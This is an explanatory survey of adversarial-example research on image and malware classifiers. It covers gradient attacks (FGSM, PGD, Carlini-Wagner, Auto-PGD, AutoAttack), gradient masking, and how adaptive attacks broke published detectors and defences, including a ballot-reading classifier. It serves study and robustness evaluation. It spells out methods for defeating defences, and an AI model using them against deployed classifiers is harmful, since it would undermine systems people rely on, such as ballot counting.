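# Can gradient-guided search always find an input that misleads a model, and what does this mean for defences?

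## What does it mean to say that a misleading input can always be found?

An adversarial example, or misleading input, is an input that someone has changed, within stated limits, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong even though the correct answer hasn't changed. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin give a typical example in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*. They start with a photograph of a peacock that an image-recognition network labels correctly, then change the pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference. The network now labels the image "scorpion". Other changes, just as faint, produce "Rottweiler" and "toaster".

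Anyone who has a copy of the model can make misleading inputs with little computation, because the calculus used to train a model also shows how each part of an input affects the answer. Attackers using this method have beaten most published defences, and many people conclude that a misleading input can always be found. If that were true without limits, no defence could make a model fully robust, meaning that all or nearly all ordinary inputs have no misleading counterpart. But "can be found" can mean several things that need different evidence, and "always" doesn't specify which cases are included.

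### Scores, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a score for each of c classes. Its answer is the class with the highest score. An image input is a list x of n pixel values, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The classifier computes the scores from the input using a large set of numbers, called weights, which training has fixed.

A loss is a single number that measures how bad the scores are, given the correct class. The usual choice converts the scores into probabilities and takes minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on fixed examples, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise the loss.

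The gradient tells the attacker which adjustment to make. A function is differentiable at a point if, for small enough changes, its output changes almost in proportion to them:

loss(x + r) ≈ loss(x) + r · ∇loss(x)

Here r is the change to the input, and the gradient ∇loss(x) is a list of n numbers, one for each pixel value. Each number is the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. If the entry for a pixel is 3, brightening the pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.03. If the entry is −2, darkening the pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.02. A single backward pass through a neural network computes all n entries with little computation. A gradient-guided search uses them to choose a change, recomputes them at the new point and repeats. The approximation is only good near x, so the gradient at x doesn't reliably predict the loss for inputs further away.

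### The papers of 2013

People fooled classifiers before anyone used gradients for it. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace the research back to 2004, when studies of spam filters showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email could get it past a linear filter and leave the message readable.

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, but dating from 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradients to attack non-linear classifiers too. Their main target was software that detects malicious PDF files by counting keywords. Removing content tends to corrupt a PDF, so they let the attacker add keywords but never delete them. A linear support vector machine (a classifier whose boundary between classes is flat) missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 additions. An attacker who had no access to the detector and trained a copy on 100 sample files did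 nearly as well.

Later that year Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported the same weakness in image-recognition networks and coined the term "adversarial examples". For each image, they looked for the smallest change that would make the network return a chosen wrong label. This is hard to solve exactly, so they used a standard optimisation routine to approximate it. The search succeeded on every image they tried, in every network they studied. On handwritten digits, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable to a person, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. This suggests that misleading inputs lie very close to ordinary ones but are rare among the inputs around them, so a directed search finds them where random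 sampling mostly fails.

### What the attacker may do

A perturbation set is the collection of changes an attacker may make to an input. Researchers usually define it by a distance and a limit ε: the attacker may choose any x′ whose distance from x is at most ε. Three distances are common. The l∞ distance is the largest change to any single value, the l2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of squared changes), and the l0 distance is the number of values that change at all. Take an image of only four pixels and two possible changes to it:

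| Change to the four values | l∞ | l2 | l0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +0.03, −0.03, +0.03, 0 | 0.03 | 0.052 | 3 |
| 0, 0, 0, +0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 |

Under a common limit of 8/255 (about 0.031) in l∞ distance, the attacker may make the faint change to three pixels but not the strong change to one. If the limit is instead one changed pixel, the attacker may make the strong change but not the faint one. A defence that works against attacks limited by one distance can therefore fail against attacks limited by another.

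These distances are a proxy for the real requirement, that the correct answer stays the same. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that such limits match real threats poorly. They argue that the limits are still useful because they are well-defined, and because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) are more critical of the practice in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They give the example of a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past an automated copyright filter. The pirate can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers are cooperating with him and will tolerate visible changes. The set of permitted inputs is therefore very large, and no simple distance describes it.

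The perturbation set is one part of a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge, permitted changes and computing budget. The goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and design, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing against white-box attackers. Defenders cannot reasonably expect a defence's design to stay secret, and a defence that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less. The computing budget gets less attention than the rest, though *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) lists computational effort, along with knowledge and constraints, among the things that define an attacker.

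### Existence, search and proof

Fix a model, an input x that it classifies correctly, and a perturbation set around x. The statement that a misleading input "can be found" could then mean any of the following:

- Existence: the perturbation set contains at least one input that the model gets wrong.
- Findability: some search, within a stated budget, reaches such an input.
- Findability by gradient: a search that steps along the model's own gradient reaches one within that budget.

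The defender's corresponding claim is a certificate, a proof that no change within the perturbation set alters the model's answer on x.

If a gradient-guided search finds a misleading input, then some search can find one, and such an input exists. A valid certificate proves that no such input exists, so no search can find one. The popular argument relies on the reverse inferences, which are invalid.

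A misleading input can exist without a practical way to find it. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and within a limit of 8/255 each can take up to 17 levels, which allows roughly 10 to the power 3,780 different images. Checking them all would in theory show whether any of them misleads the model, but Carlini and colleagues note that the exact worst case is usually intractable, so testers have to approximate it. Theorists therefore treat existence and search as separate problems, which Bastounis and colleagues call inevitability and computability. In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ2 Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) studied networks with random weights whose layers shrink with depth. They show that for most such networks, a small change to most inputs can mislead the network. They also show that gradient descent with small enough steps finds such a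 change.

An attacker can find a misleading input even when the model's own gradient is no help. In *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) imagine a classifier that reports "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat" and is then changed to report only "airplane". A tiny change to the image no longer changes the output, so the gradient is zero and gives an attacker no direction. But the model still misclassifies every image it misclassified before. The attacker can train a smooth substitute model, compute misleading inputs for it, and send them to the original, which very often misclassifies them too.

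This is gradient masking, where misleading inputs still exist but the gradient is a poor guide to them. It also happens without any such trick. In the PDF experiments, the neural networks at first looked much more robust than the support vector machines because their output was almost flat around most malicious files, so the search stopped after a few steps. Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled each file towards the features of legitimate ones, and the search then found misleading inputs. The talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* describes a published defence where following the gradient to raise the loss made the model more accurate. When the speaker reversed the direction by changing one character in the code, accuracy fell to 5%, compared with 92% on unaltered inputs.

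A search that finds no misleading input is weak evidence that none exists, and how weak depends on the search. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. A failed directed attack is far better evidence, but it still isn't proof. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked a model that had undergone adversarial training, in which a model learns from misleading inputs generated against it during training. The model's robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified correctly after a stated attack, was 47% on images with l∞ changes of up to 0.031. This figure is an upper limit on its worst-case accuracy, since a better attack might succeed on some of the remaining images. Athalye and colleagues note that an attacker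 needs to show only one way past a defence, while the defender must show that there is none.

Failing to prove that no misleading input exists does not show that one does. Szegedy and colleagues computed, for each layer of a well-known image network, a cap on how much the layer can enlarge a change to its input. Small caps would certify that no small change to the image can alter the network's answer. The caps for the eight layers they listed ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. A bound that loose guarantees almost nothing, but they stress that it does not establish that a misleading input exists. The calculation assumes that every layer enlarges the change as much as it can, which may never happen on a real image.

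Suppose an attack fails on 60 out of 100 images, and a prover can certify 35 of those 60. Certified accuracy is then 35%, which is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, and robust accuracy is 60%, which is an upper bound. For the remaining 25 of the 60, nobody knows whether a misleading input exists.

### What "always" covers

"Always" may range over models, inputs, perturbation sets and budgets, and at the extremes the answer is easy.

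The claim that a misleading input can always be found has to be about accurate models, because some inaccurate ones have no misleading inputs. A classifier that answers "cat" to everything provably has none, since no change to a picture of a cat can alter its correct answer. But it is useless, because with ten equally common classes it is right 10% of the time. Szegedy and colleagues found a milder version of the same effect. When they penalised large weights in a linear digit classifier so heavily that its test error rose from 7.4% to 20%, the changes needed to fool it more than doubled in average size, from 0.062 to 0.14. Whether every accurate model must have misleading inputs is a question for theorems, many of which include accuracy as a condition.

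If the perturbation limit is smaller than one step of brightness, the attacker cannot change a stored image at all, so a correct answer stays correct. If there is no limit, the attacker can replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. Athalye and colleagues use this to test attack software. With unlimited changes, an attack should bring accuracy down to 0%, and if it does not, something is wrong with the attack. (A classifier that always gives the same answer is an exception.) But that 0% counts "dog" as an error because the original label was "cat", even though the attacker has changed the correct answer and the model has not been misled in any interesting sense. The claim that a misleading input can always be found is only informative for perturbation sets between these extremes that are large enough to give the attacker some room and small enough, or well enough chosen, to keep the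 correct answer fixed. Gilmer and colleagues make this a general condition on threat models, saying that a useful one should allow no attack or defence that is both practical and always successful.

When the claim is about inputs, "always" tends to mean "nearly always". Bastounis and colleagues write that experiments suggest the weakness is present in all convolutional networks, the standard type for images, and affects almost any image. Szegedy and colleagues succeeded on every image they tried, but they searched for the smallest change that worked, with no fixed limit on its size. When there is a limit, the success rate depends on it. The limited attack on the adversarially trained model above failed on almost half of the images.

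The claim also depends on the attacker's budget and on whether the attacker or the defender moves first. "For every model there is an attack that beats it" is a much weaker statement than "there is one attack that beats every model". Plain gradient steps don't satisfy the stronger statement, because they can fail on a model that masks its gradients. The weaker statement describes an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs after the defence is fixed and with knowledge of how it works. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the order matters a great deal. If the attacker must choose a method first, the defender can collect examples it produces and train against them.

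The version of the claim worth testing is that for any accurate model and nearly any ordinary input, an attacker with white-box access and a realistic amount of computation can find a small change that makes the model err. This could be false because some accurate models have few misleading inputs, in which case full robustness is attainable. It could also be false because the inputs exist but finding them takes too much computation. Cryptography is in roughly this position, since a key that unlocks the message always exists and the defender relies on nobody being able to find it. Goodfellow and Papernot wrote in 2017 that no one yet knew whether defence was hopeless in theory or whether the right strategy would give defenders the kind of advantage they have in cryptography.

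## How does gradient-guided search work?

An attacker who has a model's weights can treat the search for a misleading input as an optimisation problem. Given an input x, its correct class y and a limit ε, the attacker tries to

maximise L(x′, y), subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel value i

where L is the loss and d is a distance such as l∞ or l2. For a neural network, the loss usually has many separate peaks inside the perturbation set, and no practical method is sure to find the highest.

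The attacker wants a wrong answer, which is not the same as a high loss. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class. Suppose a ten-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and splits the rest evenly among the other nine. The loss is 0.92, and the answer is right. If the model instead gives the correct class 0.45 and one other class 0.55, the loss is only 0.80, but the answer is wrong. Some attacks fail because cross-entropy is a poor stand-in for the attacker's goal.

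### A single step

The simplest method is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It computes the gradient once and takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1. Under an l∞ limit, each pixel can move independently by up to ε. If the loss changed linearly with the input, the best step would move every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Under an l2 limit, the best step follows the gradient itself, scaled to length ε.

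A linear example shows why such small changes can have a large effect. A classifier takes a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, multiplies each of the 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and outputs "cat" if the total is above 0. For one photograph the total is 1. The attacker lowers every pixel with a positive weight by 0.011 and raises every pixel with a negative weight by 0.011. Each change lowers the total by only 0.01 × 0.011 = 0.00011, but all 10,000 together lower it by 1.1, to −0.1, so the classifier no longer outputs "cat".

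Now suppose that someone tosses a coin to decide whether to raise or lower each pixel by 0.01. Each contribution still has a size of 0.0001, but about half are positive and half negative, so they mostly cancel. The sum of n such independent terms is typically about √n times the size of one term, which here is √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01. The directed change is therefore 100 times as effective as the random one. To move the score by 1, random changes would typically need a size of 1 per pixel, the whole range from black to white.

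In general, if there are n weights of size m, the directed change moves the score by εmn and a random one by about εm√n, so the ratio is √n. It is about 55 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels and about 518 for one of 299 by 299. (If the weights differ in size the ratio is smaller, and if one weight dominates all the others it is close to 1.)

For a linear classifier, no change within the l∞ limit does more damage than the one the fast gradient sign method produces. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and with ε = 0.25 the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. A neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the images that the method produced against it. A network of the same type, trained on digits with random noise added to every pixel, still misclassified 86.2% of the attack images. Random noise hardly ever points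 in the harmful direction, so the network learned little from it about resisting the attack.

Neural networks are not linear, however, so the method is not exact for them. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* attributes their vulnerability to misleading inputs entirely to their being nearly linear, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports significantly more non-linearity along the fast gradient sign direction than along random ones. One large step can still work. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) proves that a single gradient step succeeds with high probability on networks with random weights. For trained networks, an attacker usually does better by taking smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each.

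### Many steps

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, does this. (The name comes from minimising, and an attacker who climbs the loss is descending its negative.) Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. Under an l∞ limit each iteration computes

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇L(xᵗ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves a point that has left the perturbation set to the nearest point inside it. For l∞ this only means cutting off each pixel at its limits. Take a pixel with a brightness of 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, and a limit of 8. It may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. If the search has brought it to 107 and the next step adds 2, the projection cuts 109 back to 108. A pixel that started at 250 can only go up to 255, because no image has a brighter value.

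The search usually begins at a random point in the perturbation set, and the attacker can repeat it from new random points. These repeats are called restarts, and an image counts as broken if any run succeeds. Mądry and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.3. The network classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly.

| Attack | Steps per run | Runs | Robust accuracy |
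| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast gradient sign | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

The model is the same in every row, so the share of digits that the attack succeeded on rose from 3.2% in the first row to 9.5% in the last only because the search became more thorough. According to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), restarts are especially useful against models trained for robustness, because they let the attacker explore more of the perturbation set.

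Mądry and colleagues also tested how much a search misses when it stops at a local peak. They took five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each. The runs ended at many peaks that were far apart but very similar in height, with no extreme outliers. This is good evidence that restarting PGD thousands of times on those networks would achieve little. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would find much higher peaks than PGD does, though they acknowledge that an isolated higher peak could exist. Comparing peaks of cross-entropy is also useful only if cross-entropy is the right loss to maximise.

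### The smallest change that works

PGD fixes the limit and asks whether the model errs within it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead looked for the smallest change that makes the model return a chosen wrong class t. Szegedy and colleagues had posed the same problem in 2013, and Carlini and Wagner's contribution was to find a form of it that standard optimisers solve well. For l2 distance, the attacker minimises

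‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′)

where

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Z(x′)ᵢ is the model's score for class i before it converts scores into probabilities. The function f measures how far class t is behind the highest-scoring other class. With κ = 0, f reaches 0 once class t catches up, and after that the optimiser only shrinks the change. With a larger κ, the optimiser continues until class t leads by κ, which produces higher-confidence misclassifications.

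The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If it is too small, the optimiser leaves the image almost unchanged and the attack fails. Raising c makes the attack more likely to succeed, but too high a value changes the image more than necessary. On MNIST the attack rarely worked with c below 0.1 and always worked with c above 1, though with larger changes. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest c that works, using 20 rounds of binary search with up to 10,000 optimisation steps in each.

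"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) keeps pixel values between 0 and 1 by writing each pixel as x′ᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1) and letting the optimiser vary wᵢ, instead of cutting off values outside the range. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every wᵢ gives a valid pixel. A stored image has only 256 levels per value, so the result must also be rounded, which can undo a very small attack. When this happened, Carlini and Wagner adjusted pixels one at a time until the attack worked again. They made a large image-recognition network err by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. Text is a harder case because words have no intermediate values between them.

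The choice of f made a large difference. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates on MNIST, aiming at randomly chosen wrong classes. Searches using the gap between raw scores, as in the formula above, always succeeded, with an average l2 change of 3.47. Searches using cross-entropy also always succeeded, but with an average change of 4.35. With three candidates built on probabilities, searches reached the target class only 44% to 55% of the time. The model is often so confident on an ordinary image that small changes barely affect the probabilities. The average gradient of cross-entropy was about a millionth at the original image and about a half at the nearest misleading input. A value of c large enough to start the search was therefore about a million times too large for the rest of it.

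### Step sizes and losses

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identifies two reasons why PGD can fail and make a model look more robust than it is: its fixed step size and its use of cross-entropy loss. Large steps overshoot peaks in the loss, while small steps may never leave a region where the loss is low. In the paper's tests, PGD stopped improving after a few iterations unless the steps were extremely small, and extremely small steps didn't give better results. A high iteration count is therefore little evidence that an attack was strong.

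Auto-PGD, a replacement for standard projected gradient descent (PGD), starts with steps of 2ε, wide enough to cross the whole perturbation set. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving. After each halving, it resumes from the best point it has found. The user chooses only the number of iterations.

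They also proposed a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), where logits are the model's raw scores for each class. Like Carlini and Wagner's loss, it takes the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes. It then divides this by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by 1,000 changes neither this ratio nor the model's answers.

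Croce and Hein compared the methods on 43 models that other researchers had trained to resist l∞ attacks. Switching from the most reliable fixed-step PGD to Auto-PGD lowered average robust accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points. Replacing cross-entropy with either of the losses based on raw scores lowered it by 4 to 5.5 points, so on these models the loss mattered more than the step rule. Some individual models had much larger differences. On one CIFAR-10 model with 81.3% accuracy on unaltered images, robust accuracy was 79.7% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 41.2% under Auto-PGD with DLR.

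### When the gradient rounds to zero

The cross-entropy attack failed on that model because of how computers store numbers. The gradient of cross-entropy is

∇L = (p_y − 1) ∇Z_y + Σᵢ≠ᵧ pᵢ ∇Zᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of class i. If the model is confident enough, the computer rounds p_y to exactly 1 and the other probabilities to 0. Every coefficient in the formula is then 0, and so is the gradient, even if the scores themselves respond strongly to the input. When Croce and Hein divided the model's scores by a constant, which changes none of its answers, ordinary PGD started working again.

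Defensive distillation, a well-known earlier defence, had benefited from the same effect. It trains a second network to imitate the probabilities of a first, and it had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner found in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) that it did this by making the scores very large. They scaled the scores back down, made two other minor changes to a standard attack, and reached the chosen wrong class on 96.4% of images.

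A model's gradient can be zero even when nobody intended a defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) studies classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. The attacker is a compromised printing company that wants an apparently empty bubble to count as a vote. The task is easy, so the networks become extremely confident. For one image, a network gave scores of 49.2 for "filled" and −48.6 for "blank". To turn scores into probabilities, the computer raises e to the power of each score, which here gives about 2.4 × 10²¹ and 8.0 × 10⁻²², and divides each result by their total. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding the second number to the first doesn't change the first, and dividing the second by the total gives a number so small that the computer stores it as 0. The probabilities are therefore exactly 1 and 0, which makes the gradient exactly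 zero. A similar image with scores of 18.5 and −18.1 gave a usable gradient.

Mahmood and colleagues trained one ResNet-20 only on clearly filled and clearly blank bubbles. All 1,000 of the clear bubbles they tested on it had a zero gradient on the first step. A random start doesn't reliably fix this, because zero gradients are so common that the search can run into one later. DLR doesn't work here either, because it needs a third-highest score and there are only two classes. They kept only its numerator, the gap between the two scores, and ran Auto-PGD with both losses. The table gives the robust accuracy of two ResNet-20 networks, one of which was also trained on doubtful marks.

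| Training images | Loss | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear bubbles only | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear bubbles only | Score gap | 100% | 99.5% | 50% | 0% |
| With doubtful marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| With doubtful marks | Score gap | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A limit of 255/255 allows any change to the input, so the 100% in the first row must be a failure of the attack. The third row is also wrong, because it shows robust accuracy rising when the attacker gets more freedom. In the second row, where the attack worked, the first network still resisted every change of up to 4/255 and nearly every change of up to 16/255. The broken attack had hidden a complete failure in the other network and exaggerated the first network's resistance, some of which appears to be real. No one could have worked out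 the size of the exaggeration from the cross-entropy results alone.

### AutoAttack

Choosing a loss and a step size separately for each model leaves a lot of room for error, especially if the person choosing has also built the defence. Croce and Hein therefore combined four attacks into a suite called AutoAttack, with the same settings for every model:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.
- Auto-PGD with a version of DLR that aims in turn at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
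- The FAB attack from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a boundary between classes.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients at all. It tries random changes, looks at the model's scores, and keeps the changes that help, up to 5,000 queries per image.

An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. The suite includes Square Attack because it doesn't use gradients, so misleading gradients don't affect it. Square Attack is weaker than the gradient-based attacks against most CIFAR-10 models, often by 5 to 10 percentage points. But one CIFAR-10 model with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4% had 32.3% under the best gradient-based attack and 20.4% under Square Attack. FAB broke no images on that model. Square Attack was also the strongest of the four on most of the MNIST models.

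Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components, mostly from papers at leading conferences. For all but one, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the exception, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and the original evaluation had used 180 restarts of 200 iterations each. Attacks on models with random components need an averaged gradient, and attacks on non-differentiable models may need other adaptations.

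AutoAttack has since become a standard test. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes RobustBench, a public leaderboard that used AutoAttack to rank more than 120 models. The leaderboard lists the AutoAttack result next to the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found, since other attacks sometimes do better. Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test for new defences and don't claim it is the best possible attack.

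### What a failed run shows

A local search may miss the input with the highest loss, so the robust accuracy it measures is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. That bound can be very loose, and the reported figure alone doesn't show how loose. One MNIST model in Croce and Hein's tests had a reported robust accuracy of 64.25%, which AutoAttack reduced to 0%. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues, the figure fell only from 47.0% to 44.0%.

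Athalye and colleagues list several signs of a bad search besides the failure of unlimited attacks. One is a single-step attack beating one with many steps, and another is an attack that uses only the model's outputs beating one that uses the weights. If trying 100,000 random points finds a misleading input where the gradient-based search found none, the gradient caused the failure. A larger limit should also make an attack more successful, and the ballot classifiers failed this test.

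Only a proof can show how much a search might have missed. The most robust MNIST model in Croce and Hein's comparison had a certified accuracy of 93.32%, meaning it was proven to classify at least that share of the test digits correctly under any allowed change. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so a better search could mislead the model on at most another 0.64% of the digits.

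## How have defences fared against attackers who knew their design?

AutoAttack runs the same four searches against every model, while an adaptive attacker builds a search to suit the defence. Since 2017, researchers have re-tested published defences with adaptive attacks, often several defences at a time, and found nearly all of them much weaker than first reported. The re-tests also show how much of the attacks' success came from the gradient and how much from the people using it.

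### Ten detectors

By 2017, attempts to make models classify misleading inputs correctly had failed so often that many defenders tried to detect and reject such inputs instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose them. They considered an attacker who doesn't know the detector exists, one who knows its design but not its weights, and one who knows both.

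Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their authors believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about them, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the authors had used. One detector, a network that reads the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of misleading images from simple attacks. Against the stronger attack it caught 81%, and it rejected 28% of ordinary images.

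None of the ten defences withstood an attacker with full knowledge of them. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. In one typical design, the defender retrains a digit classifier with an eleventh class for misleading images. The new classifier caught 98.5% of the misleading digits that Carlini and Wagner had made against the old one. But it is also a differentiable network, so they ran the same search on it. The search always succeeded, and the average l2 change to the image rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. An attacker who lacked the weights and used a substitute trained on different data still succeeded 98% of the time.

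Another detector checked directions in which ordinary MNIST digits hardly vary, because misleading digits varied more along them. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the border of the image, where MNIST pixels are nearly always exactly 0 and a typical attack raises them slightly. It had little to do with what made the digits misleading, and Carlini and Wagner found no such difference on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, an attacker can avoid detection by not changing the image along those directions.

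The detector that held up best switches off random parts of the network, runs the image through it 30 times, and rejects the image if the answers vary too much. Carlini and Wagner's first attack with full knowledge treated "rejected" as an extra class, and the detector still caught 60% of the resulting images. They found that because the measure of variation used probabilities, no single value of the constant c suited the whole search, as in their earlier work. They then fixed several random patterns of switched-off parts, each of which gives an ordinary network, and looked for one change to the image that would fool all of these networks. This worked 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the changes had to be about five times as large as without the detector, but they were still invisible. Carlini and Wagner call this detector the only one of the ten that they did not completely break.

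### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose authors claimed white-box robustness without a proof. They concluded that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking that results from the way a defence is built. They broke six of these completely and the seventh partly. They also describe three ways a defence can spoil the gradient and how an attacker can get around each.

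A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, often because some step of the calculation jumps instead of changing smoothly. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. Pixels at 0.52 and 0.53 both become 0.5, so the gradient through the rounding step is zero. But a change of 8/255 takes the pixel from 0.52 to 0.551, which rounds to 0.6. The gradient shows no effect from changing this pixel, even though rounding makes the change about three times larger.

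The remedy is backward-pass differentiable approximation. A network computes its scores in a forward pass, from the input to the output, and computes the gradient in a backward pass, from the loss to the input. At each step of the search, the attacker does the following:

1. Run the current image through the whole defence, including the rounding, and compute the loss.
2. Work backwards through the classifier to get the gradient with respect to the rounded image.
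3. In place of the rounding, work backwards through a smooth function that resembles it. The simplest choice returns its input unchanged, which means using the gradient for the rounded image as if it were the gradient for the original.
4. Change the image in that direction, project it back into the perturbation set, and repeat.

If the classifier's gradient for the example pixel is positive, the search keeps raising the pixel from 0.52. The loss doesn't change until the pixel passes 0.55 and its rounded value jumps to 0.6. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the search needs more steps than usual. The attacker keeps the real rounding in the forward pass because Athalye and colleagues found that replacing a hard-to-differentiate component in both passes failed completely against one defence and worked far less well against another.

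Athalye and colleagues used this method on thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding's designers had reported a robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 50% against their own attack, or 80% when they added adversarial training. Athalye's team replaced each jump in the encoding with a ramp in the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 0% without adversarial training and 30% with it. Adversarial training alone kept 47%, so adding the encoding had made the model less robust. The designers had trained the model against their own weak attack, which didn't prepare it for a stronger one. Their original results had contained a warning sign. Misleading images made for a different model had cut accuracy to 67%, well below the 80% it kept under their white-box attack, even though that attack had full access to the model.

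Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices while classifying. One ICLR defence resizes each image to a random size and places it at random within a larger frame. The gradient from one run fits that run's size and position, and the next run will use different ones. The attacker therefore maximises the average loss over the defence's random choices t. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from k random draws:

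∇E[L(t(x′), y)] ≈ (1/k) · ( ∇L(t₁(x′), y) + … + ∇L(tₖ(x′), y) )

Against a defence that makes random choices, the attacker can average the gradient over several new draws of those choices at every step, a method called expectation over transformation. The parts of the gradient that differ between draws tend to cancel, while the parts they share remain. With ten independent draws, the random part shrinks to about a third of its size.

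The resizing defence's designers had dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible". The model kept 32.8% accuracy under their own strongest attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image in all ten trials.

Vanishing and exploding gradients occur when a defence processes the input through a long loop before classifying it. PixelDefend, for example, uses a model of ordinary images to move each input towards a more typical image nearby. Computing the gradient through this loop multiplies the derivatives of all its steps, so the result can be too small or too large to guide an attacker's search. For example, a hundred factors of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003, and a hundred factors of 1.1 multiply to about 14,000.

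The attacker can avoid the loop by searching only among images that the loop leaves unchanged. Let g be the loop and f the classifier. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h such that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z, then varies z using only the gradient of f(h(z)), which doesn't involve the loop. For PixelDefend, an approximate backward pass was enough, and accuracy fell from a reported 46% to 9%.

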